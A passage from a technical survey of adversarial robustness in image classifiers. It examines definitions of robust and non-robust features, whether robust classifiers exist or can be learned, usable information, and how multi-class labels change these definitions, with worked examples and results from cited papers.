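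Tsilivis and Kempe compared architectures by computing the five leading features of seven kernels for a picture of a car. The features looked similar across the kernels. The fourth seemed to capture the picture's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. This is good evidence that the leading features do not depend much on the architecture. But the leading features are mostly robust, so the comparison shows less about the fragile features further down the list, which are the ones used to explain adversarial examples.

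Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features, but found that in general this does not give non-trivial accuracy without giving up robustness. Their definition may be part of the reason, since it counts a feature as robust if an attack cannot drive its accuracy close to zero. Three features that are each right on 40% of attacked pictures would all qualify, but a majority vote among them might be right on only 10%. In the 2019 framework, a positively weighted vote of robust features has a positive average score under attack, although this does not guarantee high robust accuracy either.

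### What the kernel fixes and what it leaves open

The kernel replaces the class of all functions with a fixed list of features. There is no need to choose coordinates for a layer or a limit on slope, and mixtures of listed features don't count as features. The list is unique only if the eigenvalues differ. If two are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally good, and if they are close, replacing a few training pictures can change the eigenvectors a lot. Small eigenvalues usually lie close together, so individual features far down the list are probably less stable than the leading ones.

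The kernel also depends on how the network is parameterized. The final weights contribute g(x)·g(x′) to it. Rotating the penultimate layer doesn't change this product, but replacing u₁ and u₂ with v₁ and v₂ does. In the infinitely wide limit, the architecture and its conventions for scaling the weights determine the kernel, so the choice of coordinates becomes part of the choice of architecture.

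The scaling of the inputs also matters. Suppose we divide each of the three coordinates by its standard deviation before computing the linear kernel, while the adversary keeps the same budget on the original inputs. The leading feature is then the sum of the rescaled x₁ and x₂, which is non-robust, with usefulness 0.89 and robust usefulness −0.11. Whether robust features have the largest eigenvalues therefore depends partly on how the kernel measures distance compared with how the adversary does. Image pipelines usually rescale each colour channel as a whole, which has a much smaller effect.

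The features of a network of ordinary width also depend on how it is trained. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a convolutional network as it trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The kernel moved further from its starting point in the first few epochs under adversarial training than under standard training, then settled much earlier, with more of its weight on the 20 largest eigenvalues. They conclude that adversarial training learns new robust features and gives the robust ones more weight. In Elimadi's small networks, by contrast, adversarial training only had to drop features from a list fixed in advance. If Tsilivis and Kempe are right about real networks, a robust classifier needs functions that are missing from a standard network's features.

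## Robust functions that exist and robust functions that can be learned

A network can lack robust features because the data allow none or because training did not find them. If every function is allowed, all informative data have a useful non-robust feature, because every useful feature has a non-robust counterpart. The existence of a robustly useful feature does not become trivial in the same way. Suppose that a cat picture and a dog picture lie at most 2ε apart. The input z halfway between them is within ε of both, so the adversary can turn either picture into z. For any function f, the label times the feature at z is f(z) for the cat and −f(z) for the dog, so the worst cases for the two pictures add up to at most zero.

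If every cat can be paired with its own dog in this way, no function has positive robust usefulness. This follows from the data, the norm and the budget, so no choice of feature class can change it. If the pairing covers only some of the pictures, robust usefulness still has an upper limit. For features that lie between −1 and 1 and are not rescaled, the maximum is 2r − 1, where r is the best robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. This is because such a feature is an average of classifiers, one for each threshold at which it could be cut, and the worst perturbation for the feature is also the worst for each classifier.

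In the example with four pictures and ε = 0.2, only Cat B and Dog C lie within 0.4 of each other. An attack can make any classifier misclassify at least one of them, so r is 75% and the limit is 0.5. The ears feature exceeded this limit, with a robust usefulness of 0.60, only because the rescaling gave Cat A a value of 1.67.

### Classes that lie apart

If every positive input lies more than 2ε from every negative input, a perfectly robust feature exists:

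f(z) = +1 if z is within ε of a positive input, −1 if z is within ε of a negative input, and 0 otherwise

The two conditions never conflict, because if z were within ε of both a positive and a negative input, the triangle inequality would put those inputs at most 2ε apart. An allowed perturbation moves an input x by at most ε, so y · f(x + δ) = 1 for every input and every allowed perturbation. If the labels are equally common, f has mean zero, unit variance and a robust usefulness of 1. If they are not, the usefulness of f after centring and scaling equals the ceiling √(1 − m²), with or without an attack.

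Cat B and Dog C are 0.2 apart, so this works for the four pictures at every budget below 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the new feature has a robust usefulness of 1, compared with 0.5 for the texture.

The feature f jumps at the edges of the neighbourhoods, but a robust feature need not jump. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use distances instead. Let d₊(z) and d₋(z) be the distances from z to the nearest positive and the nearest negative input, and let the classes lie at least 2r apart, where r is now a distance. Define

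f(z) = (d₋(z) − d₊(z)) / (2r)

At a positive input, d₊ is 0 and d₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At a negative input, f is at most −1. Moving z by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r and its slope is at most 1/r. A perturbation smaller than r therefore cannot change the sign of f at any of these inputs.

Yang and colleagues tested whether photographs meet the condition by searching four image datasets for the closest pair of pictures with different labels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection. They measured distances in max norm, with colour values from 0 to 1.

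| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training set | Training-set distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Any ratio above 2 is enough. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training pictures (a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture). Restricted ImageNet also had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

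For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106. If we sort the ten classes into two groups and clip the distance function to the range from −1 to 1, the clipped function equals the label on every training picture and has a slope of at most 9.4. At ε = 0.031, its robust usefulness on those pictures is therefore at least 1 − 0.031/0.106 = 0.71.

These are distances between the pictures in a sample, whereas the theorem concerns all pictures that the distribution can produce. In high dimensions the difference is large. Suppose we fill 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10's size with random colour values and give each one of two labels by coin toss. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart, further than in any of the real datasets. Yet no feature of these pictures would be useful for predicting the labels of new ones.

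Yang and colleagues acknowledge that what holds for a sample may not hold for the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs with different labels must at least be too rare to appear in the test sets, and as a proof of concept they built networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. They also cite work that computes a lower bound on the error of any robust classifier. This bound is zero for standard datasets and typical perturbation budgets.

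Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists than the distances are. People label photographs accurately, and invisible changes do not alter their answers, so some robust classifier exists for the pictures that people see. For this reason, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the idea that robust classifiers do not exist.

### Robust functions that must vary

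*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) defined robust features without using labels. A feature is a function F that assigns a number to each of the n points in a dataset X. It is (ε, δ)-robust if moving every point by at most ε changes the list of n numbers by at most δ in L2 distance. A constant function would pass this test, so the squared deviations of the numbers from their mean must also add up to 1. The 2019 definitions use the same centring and scaling, apart from a factor of √n.

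Their construction turns the dataset into a graph. Each data point is a node, and an edge joins any two points at most T apart. Among all lists of numbers v with mean zero and squares that add up to 1, they take the one that minimises

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all edges

This gives neighbouring points similar values. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph's Laplacian, and the second eigenvalue λ₂ is the minimum that it achieves. Let λ⁺ stand for eigenvalues of the graph with threshold T + 2ε and λ⁻ for those with threshold T − 2ε. Garg and colleagues prove that, up to a flip of all signs, the feature changes by at most

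2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

For the four pictures with T = 4 and ε = 0.2, edges join Cat B, Dog C and Dog D to one another and leave Cat A alone. The edges are the same at thresholds of 3.6 and 4.4, and λ₂ is zero at both, so the bound is zero and the feature is perfectly robust. After rescaling, the feature is 1.73 for Cat A and −0.58 for the other three pictures. Its usefulness is 0.58, close to that of the ears, although its construction used no labels. This is not guaranteed in general, because a robust function that varies across photographs might only track their brightness.

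Garg and colleagues also prove a limit on all other functions. If any (ε, δ)-robust function exists, then the feature from the graph with threshold 2ε/3 changes by no more than

δ · √( 8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂) )

under perturbations of up to ε/6. Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any point has at threshold ε, and the eigenvalues belong to the graph with threshold ε/3. Read backwards, a fragile graph feature shows that every function that varies this much is fragile to some degree. The cause is the one that limits pairs of pictures. A robust function can change only a little between two points that an adversary can bring together, so it varies little across a dataset in which short steps connect everything.

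This result describes the data without naming a class of functions, much as Nakkiran later demanded, but it needs dense data. CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie at least 0.212 apart, so a graph with a threshold of around 0.031 splits into at least ten pieces. Both λ₂ and λ₃ are then zero and the limit is infinite. Garg and colleagues say that getting meaningful values would often require an extremely large dataset, and they call the bound mainly theoretical. They also tested the first bound on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits and, after removing one outlier, found a correlation of 0.52 with the error of adversarially trained networks under attack.

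Another example in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) is the task of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a larger concentric sphere in high dimensions. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are almost always about √2 · R apart. Linking points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2 therefore connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated, which gives a near-perfect robust classifier. Earlier researchers had found it extremely hard to train standard networks to be robust on this task. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that a simple rule based on the length of the input also solves it, so the difficulty lies with the networks.

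### Robust functions that are hard to compute or to find

In a simple construction by Nakkiran, whether a robust function exists depends on the feature class. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and each of n coordinates equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The product of a coordinate and the label averages only 0.02, so every linear feature has negative robust usefulness. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every attack. With 10,000 coordinates, the sign of the sum of the rounded coordinates matches the label 97.7% of the time.

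A robust function may also be impractical to compute. In Nakkiran's other construction, the input is a list z of random bits together with one small number that reveals the label g(z). No reasonably fast program can predict g(z) from z better than by guessing, so once the adversary erases the small number, every fast classifier does little better than chance. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because z determines g(z), but it would take too long to run.

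Bubeck and colleagues study how much computation it takes to find a robust classifier. Their result concerns statistical-query algorithms, which cannot use individual examples and can only query the average of a function of the input and label, returned with a small error. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples.

For every robustness level M and every budget ε, there is a task in d dimensions for which a fast algorithm learns an accurate linear classifier. With unlimited computing time, a learner can find a classifier for this task that withstands L2 changes of size M from a number of examples polynomial in d. But a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d to find one that withstands L2 changes of size ε, even if the answers to its queries are exponentially precise.

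The hard part of the construction starts from Gaussian noise and a randomly chosen subspace. The subspace contains two well-separated distributions, one for each label, whose means, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. A learner that can use only averages over the data therefore gets almost no information about where the subspace lies.

Statistical queries don't cover every algorithm, so this is strong evidence of difficulty but not a proof for all learners. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built a task that is hard for every efficient learner under a standard cryptographic assumption, even though it has a robust classifier that tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) notes that this classifier runs efficiently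 only against a constant number of errors, and repairs the construction with error-correcting codes. It also gives a task whose hardness depends only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. In that task, an efficient classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the input bits, but no efficient learner can find any non-trivial robust classifier.

### A parity and a threshold

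*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge et al., 2022) gives an example in which an efficient learner does succeed. Each input has a real number x₁ and a list of random bits. The parity of a hidden subset of the bits is +1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and −1 otherwise. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of the parity. The number x₁ always lies on the label's side of a threshold, at a distance of at most ε if the parity matches the label and between 2ε and 3ε if it does not.

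A linear classifier that compares x₁ with the threshold is perfectly accurate, but an adversary with budget ε can flip its prediction on half of the inputs. No linear classifier is robust. The robust rule uses x₁ when it is more than ε from the threshold and the parity otherwise. If the rule rounds the bits and uses the exact threshold, it stays correct under every change smaller than ε, for any ε below 0.5. A learner can find this rule by estimating the threshold, keeping only the examples close to it, and solving a system of linear equations to find which bits the parity uses.

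Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the parity the robust feature and x₁ the non-robust one, but neither name fits the 2019 definitions. The parity matches the label half the time, so its usefulness is zero. After centring and scaling, x₁ has usefulness 0.82 and robust usefulness 0.27 at budget ε, so it counts as a robust feature. The fully robust classifier needs both features, and measuring each one separately doesn't reveal that the parity is informative exactly where x₁ is fragile.

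Learnability also depends on the algorithm. When the bits are random, any two different parities are uncorrelated, so averages give almost no information about which bits matter. Solving equations avoids this problem because it uses individual examples. In their statistical-query paper, Bubeck and colleagues note that solving linear equations over finite fields is the only known task that is exponentially hard for statistical queries but has a fast solution.

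Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested which signals real networks use. They added a faint pattern, with a strength of 8/255, to each CIFAR-10 picture to identify its class. A normally trained network learned to use only the pattern and did no better than chance on the original pictures. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack and a budget of 6/255 produced a network that used both the pattern and the original picture content. With a one-step attack, which takes less computation, the network also used both at first, but around the eighth pass through the data it switched to the pattern alone, and its robust accuracy fell to zero.

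### How many examples a robust function needs

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a theorem that they call "No Free Robustness". For any number n of training examples, there is a family of two-label tasks with these properties:

1. Every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. One learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy for every task.
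3. Every learning algorithm, averaged over the tasks and the training examples, ends up with a robust accuracy below 51%.

Their construction resembles the one with the hard function g, but limits the number of examples instead of computing time. Let d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. The first d − 1 coordinates are random, each +1 or −1, and the label is φ(x₁, …, x_{d−1}) for some function φ with values +1 and −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. There is one task for every possible φ.

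Rounding the first d − 1 coordinates and applying φ is perfectly robust against changes smaller than 1. The sign of the last coordinate always gives the correct label on clean data, but the adversary can set that coordinate to zero, and the learner must then know φ. For any combination of coordinates that did not occur in training, φ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations. The learner has seen at most 1.2% of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average.

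Bubeck and colleagues had proved that, if robust classifiers exist, relatively few examples are enough to find one when computing time is unlimited. Prach and Lampert's result is compatible with this because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Their family has one candidate for each φ, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates is about 4.2 million.

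This pattern fits a general theorem proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026). For a class of classifiers with a given VC dimension, robust learning needs the same order of examples as ordinary learning, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. A class that contains the robust classifiers for every φ has a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million, so 50,000 examples are far too few. The linear classifiers, which are fragile here, have a VC dimension of 24.

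One method trains many classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, by minimising the error under attack, and then takes a majority vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also trains on resampled data. The majority vote may lie outside the class that the classifiers come from. This freedom is sometimes necessary, since there is a class of VC dimension 1 that cannot be robustly learned by any learner that must pick a member of the class. The robust function a learner finds may therefore lie outside the feature class that we chose in advance.

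The equality holds for the worst distribution, but robust learning can still need more data for particular distributions. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case with two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one needs at least on the order of √d examples.

On some data, finding a robust function takes little extra computing time. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution and functions for which, for some number K and every distance t, at most a share K·t of inputs lie within t of the decision boundary. The usual algorithm returns the sign of a polynomial, which can be fragile on a constant share of inputs even when the function it is compared with is very robust. The paper's new algorithm finds a classifier that is fragile at a chosen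 distance t on a share of inputs of order K·t, with clean error at most η above the best in the class. The running time is about d to the power K²/η⁴, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For small enough t the power is K²/η², which nearly matches the known limit for statistical query algorithms without any robustness requirement. The result extends *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025), which covered only linear boundaries.

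### Robust functions that training passes over

Ordinary training can also miss a robust function that is easy to find. A linear classifier can tell white pictures from black ones even after max-norm changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such pictures, some of them mislabeled, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

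*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result without relying on wrong labels. On data that form several clusters with nearly unrelated centres, an idealised form of gradient descent leads networks to an accurate but fragile solution, although robust networks exist. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) attributes such fragility to hidden units that learn an average of the cluster centres instead of detecting each one. An adversary who moves the input against this average weakens all the evidence at once.

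### Usable information

These examples make it attractive to define features relative to what a learner can find, and information theory has a ready-made concept for this. The mutual information between input and label measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this observer with a limited one. They fix a predictive family V, a set of models that turn an input into probabilities for the labels and may also ignore the input. Then they define

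H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where f[x](y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the input. The difference I_V is the usable information. If V contains every possible model, it equals the mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. If the public key is known, the message contains all the information in the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decipher it. A reader with realistic computing power can extract almost none of that information. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, whereas no processing of the input can increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues also prove that I_V can be estimated from a sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows and depends on how complex V is.

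The definition of usable information does not involve an adversary, but replacing the loss on x with the highest loss on any allowed x + δ adds one. The result could be called robust usable information. Its second term is the loss that adversarial training minimises, and the clean value minus the robust value is the information that the observer loses under attack.

This measure avoids two problems of the 2019 definitions. It depends on the best predictor in V, so adding a twin or a mixture such as x₁ + 10·x₃ to V does no harm. It also gives a sensible answer when V contains all functions. If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, an unrestricted observer loses nothing, and if close pairs make robust prediction impossible, the loss is a property of the data.

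How much of the label information is fragile, meaning lost under attack, can depend on which models the observer can use. In one of Prach and Lampert's tasks, with a typical φ and a small budget, the clean information is about one bit for both linear and unrestricted models. Under attack, it falls to almost zero for linear models but stays at about one bit for unrestricted ones.

Such a relative property can still describe the data, just as solubility in water is a property of salt. But one has to specify V and choose it independently of the network whose failures one wants to explain. If V contains only the function that a trained network computes, the measured loss is that network's vulnerability, so it cannot be the cause of that vulnerability. The claim that fragility comes from the data is more convincing if the loss is large for many different choices of V.

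Usable information also measures what a family can express, which may be more than a learner would find. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) lists a model's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions, among the factors that determine how much information is usable, but the minimum over V doesn't account for them. In the task with the hidden selection of bits, a family of networks large enough to compute a parity has full robust usable information, even if gradient descent would never find that selection. The estimation guarantee doesn't address this problem, because it only bounds the number of examples needed and assumes that the best model can be found.

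One could replace V with a training procedure and a number of examples. But the result for the white and black pictures would then depend on whether training stops after one pass or twenty, so the definition would describe the training at least as much as the data.

Prach and Lampert report a finding on CIFAR-10 that depends less on such choices. They identified linear subspaces that hold only a tiny share of the images' variance, yet classifiers given only the projections onto these subspaces reached high clean accuracy. If an adversary can move every projection to the same point, any function of the projection takes a single value under attack, so its robust usefulness is at most zero when the labels are equally common. This holds even if every function is allowed, so twins make no difference, and one trained classifier is enough to show that the projection is useful.

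A mixture such as x₁ + 10·x₃ can still cause problems, because it also has little variance compared with the budget but gets its usefulness from x₁. Using only the last principal components excludes such linear mixtures, because those components are uncorrelated with the leading ones.

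## Two labels, many labels and one class

The definitions of usefulness and robust usefulness multiply a feature by a label that is +1 or −1. To apply them to a dataset with ten classes, one first has to sort the classes into two groups. The choice of groups can change whether a feature counts as robust, even if the inputs, the feature and the perturbation budget stay the same.

### One function, four verdicts

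Three equally common classes lie on a line, with every A at 10, every B at 0 and every C at 0.5. The adversary may move an input by 0.3. The feature is f(x) = x, or −x where that sign makes it useful, shifted and scaled for each row to have mean zero and unit variance.

| Grouping | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Best robust accuracy of any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | 0.942 | 0.877 | 100% |
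| B against A and C | 0.507 | 0.442 | 67% |
| C against A and B | 0.435 | 0.370 | 67% |
| B against C, without A | 1 | −0.2 | 50% |

B and C are only 0.5 apart, so the adversary can move both to 0.25, and no function has positive robust usefulness for that pair. Without A, the standard deviation of x is 0.25, which is less than the push of 0.3. With A in the data, the standard deviation is 4.6, and the same push changes the normalized feature by only 0.07. A is also far enough away to keep the average positive in the second and third rows. In the third row, C lies between the other two classes, so no threshold on x can separate it from them, yet x still counts as a robust feature.

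So x is robust for each of the three classes against the rest, even though an attack can make any three-class classifier fail on at least a third of the inputs. There are 511 ways to split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups, and 45 ways to pick two classes and drop the others. Goh's result is for one of those pairs, trucks and frogs, and Tsilivis and Kempe's is for another, cars and planes.

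Grouping also changes what a network learns. In their work on feature averaging, Li and colleagues study data in d dimensions that form k clusters, with centres at right angles to each other and at distance √d from the origin. Each cluster belongs to one of two labels. A two-layer network trained on the two labels learns the average of each label's cluster centres, and L2 perturbations of order √(d/k) bring its robust accuracy close to zero. They then train a similar network to predict the cluster, and add up the cluster probabilities within each label. This network solves the same two-label task and withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

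The effect also appears on photographs. Li and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one label and the other five into another. A ResNet18 trained on all ten classes, with its outputs grouped afterwards, was more robust than one trained on the two merged labels. They found the same for handwritten digits grouped into odd and even. Finer labels do not guarantee robustness, though. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but can still be fooled by perturbations of order √(d/k), because each of its outputs also responds to the other clusters with the same label. Gradient descent does not find this solution.

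### What two labels hide

With two labels, evidence against one is evidence for the other, and a classifier that gives up the correct answer has to give the one remaining wrong answer. Let 1_c be the function that equals 1 for inputs of class c and 0 for all others. These functions add up to 1 for every input, so for any feature f

Σ Cov(1_c, f) = 0, summed over all classes c

With two classes, a feature's covariances with the classes are equal and opposite, so an attack that reverses one reverses the other. With more classes, an attack that lowers the covariance with one class can raise it with any of the others, or with none.

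Suppose a detector outputs 1 for cats and 0 for the other nine classes, and all ten classes are equally common. The table gives the detector's correlation with the true classes before and after three attacks, each of which makes it miss every cat.

| Attack | Correlation with cat | With dog | With each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Cats no longer trigger the detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
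| Each picture passes for a random wrong class | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cats pass for dogs and dogs for cats | −0.11 | 1 | −0.11 |

In the second row the detector is constant, so its correlation is undefined and the table lists its covariance, which is zero, instead. The detector clearly points to another class only in the last row. Negative robust usefulness was meant to capture that case, and it more or less does when there are two labels.

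Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless keep the product y · f(x) when they describe the relabelled training sets they build from ten-class data. In one of these sets, every picture of a class receives the same wrong label, and by their formula robust features should have y · f(x) below zero on average. With two labels, the usefulness of a perfect robust feature would go from 1 to −1. With ten equal classes, coded one against the rest, the usefulness of the cat detector goes from 0.6 to only −0.07 for the label "cat", and is 0.6 for whichever label the cats now carry. Other papers, including those of Springer and colleagues and the study of several training methods by Li and colleagues, also state the definitions for two labels and then run their experiments on ten classes.

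### One class against the rest

The most direct extension is to treat each class as its own two-label problem. For class c, let y_c be +1 for inputs of class c and −1 for all others, and define

usefulness for c = E[ y_c · f(x) ]

with robust usefulness defined to match. A feature then has K pairs of figures instead of one, where K is the number of classes.

This inherits the base-rate problem of unequal labels, since "the rest" is K − 1 times as common as the class. With K equal classes the highest possible usefulness is 2√(K − 1)/K:

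| Classes | Highest usefulness | Robust usefulness of a silenced detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.267 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

Dividing each figure by its ceiling makes usefulness comparable between numbers of classes, but it does not solve the problem in the last column.

That column extends the hidden disease example to K classes. An attacker can switch off a perfect detector on every picture of its class, but cannot cause a false alarm on any other picture. The switched-off detector's robust usefulness is positive whenever there are more than two classes, and it approaches half of the ceiling as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, the detector would count as non-robust only if the attacker also caused false alarms on more than 8.9% of the other pictures. Giving the class and the rest equal weight brings robust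 usefulness back to zero, as it did for the disease, but then a single class out of a thousand counts for half of the average.

Comparing classes in pairs avoids unequal base rates if the classes are equally common. It also separates B from C, which the one-versus-rest figures did not. But each feature must now be judged on 45 pairs for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand, and its mean and standard deviation differ between pairs. Some features cannot be judged on some pairs. For example, a function that only distinguishes animals from vehicles is constant on cats and dogs, so it cannot be rescaled to unit variance there.

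### Labels as vectors

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, use a version in which the label is a list of C numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A feature f maps the input to a vector of the same length as the network's penultimate layer, and β_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c. The robustness of the feature for class c is

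s_c(f) = E[ inf over δ of y_c · β_c·f(x + δ) ]

Because y_c is 0 for pictures of every other class, only pictures of class c contribute to s_c. If an attack raises a cat picture's dog score above its cat score without changing the cat score, the prediction changes but s_c for "cat" does not. The formula also does not centre the class score, so adding a positive constant to that score raises s_c.

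Singh and colleagues use the definition to improve already trained networks. They split the penultimate layer into perpendicular directions uᵢ, the eigenvectors of the activations' second-moment matrix, with eigenvalues λᵢ. For each class c, they keep the directions with the highest λᵢ · (β_c·uᵢ)² and remove the others from the class's final-layer weights β_c. This adds no computing time when the network classifies a picture, and it made networks more robust on datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

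However, the score that ranks the directions does not depend on the attack. It comes from a lower bound on s_c that equals a clean term minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty is the same for projections onto any of these directions, so only the clean term affects the order. If the labels equal the network's outputs plus noise, as Singh and colleagues assume, the clean term is the direction's usefulness without an attack. The method therefore improves robustness by discarding the directions that contribute least to the clean class scores, and the definition of robustness plays little part in choosing them.

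### Accuracy in place of correlation

Tsilivis and Kempe avoid y · f(x) altogether. In their version for k classes, a feature φ gives k scores for each input, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Two probabilities replace the two averages:

usefulness = P( the highest score in φ(x) belongs to y )

robustness = P( the highest score in φ(x + δ) belongs to y for every allowed δ )

A feature is useful if its accuracy exceeds the share of the most common class. A useful feature is non-robust if its accuracy under attack is zero or very close to zero. Adding the same constant to all scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change either accuracy, so the scores need no normalization, and outliers have no special influence.

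The drawback is that a feature becomes a complete classifier. This suits the kernel features of Tsilivis and Kempe, which have one output per class, but not the units of a penultimate layer, which have one output each. Multiplying a unit's activation by its final weights would give k scores. But if the activation is always positive, as in a ResNet, the class with the largest weight always has the highest score. Each unit would then predict the same class for every picture, and none would be useful without an added offset for each class.

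Accuracy also understates the value of features that narrow down the class without determining it. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A function that perfectly separates animals from vehicles has only two values, so it can give only two different answers, and its accuracy is at most 20%. A perfect ship detector has the same limit. But the animal-vehicle function provides 0.97 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class, while the ship detector provides only 0.47. The animal-vehicle function would therefore contribute much more to a vote among many features.

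The two definitions can also give different results for the same classifier. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a classifier predicts each label equally often and is correct on 30% of inputs under attack. Its robust usefulness in the 2019 sense is 2 · 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so it is a useful non-robust feature if its clean accuracy is above 50%. Tsilivis and Kempe would call it robust, because their definition only requires accuracy under attack to be bounded away from zero.

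### Chance, the majority guess and zero

This disagreement comes down to where one puts the zero point. With two equally common labels, random guessing and always giving the most common answer are both right half of the time, and a robust usefulness of zero corresponds to the same 50%. With more classes or unequal ones, the candidates separate:

| Robust accuracy of 30% on | Above zero? | Above chance? | Above the majority guess? |
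|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal classes | Yes | No (50%) | No (50%) |
| Ten equal classes | Yes | Yes (10%) | Yes (10%) |
| Ten classes, one with 40% of the data | Yes | Yes (10%) | No (40%) |

Always guessing the most common label is the best baseline for judging whether a feature still helps under attack, because a classifier that scores below it is less accurate than a guess made without the image. Reversing the answers of a two-label classifier with 30% robust accuracy does not fix it, because the adversary can attack the reversed classifier too, by finding perturbed inputs that the original classified correctly.

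When every class matters equally, uniform guessing is a better baseline than always predicting the most common class. With K classes, uniform guessing is right 1/K of the time on each class, while always predicting the most common class gets every other class wrong. Both strategies have a balanced accuracy of 1/K, so the choice between them doesn't matter under that metric.

A threshold of zero accuracy tests whether the attacker always wins. That suits Tsilivis and Kempe, who sort kernel features by how completely an attack defeats them, but it is a weak standard for calling a feature robust. They also measure usefulness against the majority guess but robustness against zero. On ten equal classes, a feature whose accuracy falls from 50% to 5% under attack could therefore count as robust, depending on how near zero its accuracy must be to fail, even though random guessing would be 10% accurate.

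Some conclusions rest on accuracies only slightly above chance. Springer and colleagues trained a network so that robust features pointed to the wrong classes, then tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures that they had reduced to robust features. They used four test sets, made with networks trained against increasingly large perturbations. The network's accuracy on these sets was between 11.1% and 14.3%, where chance is 10%. They interpreted this as evidence that non-robust features overlap with robust ones. Chance is a cautious baseline here, since a network that follows misleading features should do worse than guessing. The margin was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy was at least 21.8% and chance is 11.1%.

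### Features that come to indicate another class

Mouton and colleagues define features one class at a time, and call a function g_c a useful feature if it correlates with class c. They find the perturbation δ* that most increases the whole network's loss on an image x. The feature is robust if g_c(x + δ*) still correlates with c, and non-robust if it correlates with some other class j instead.

This definition is closer to the original idea of a flip than the one-versus-rest version. Under it, the silenced detector is neither robust nor non-robust, and exchanging cats and dogs makes the cat detector non-robust. But unless one sets a minimum for the correlation, a very small one is enough to make a feature non-robust. Since a feature's covariances with the classes add up to zero, a feature that correlates negatively with its own class must correlate positively with at least one other. When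 each picture is mistaken for a random wrong class, the cat detector therefore counts as non-robust because of a correlation of 0.01 with another class.

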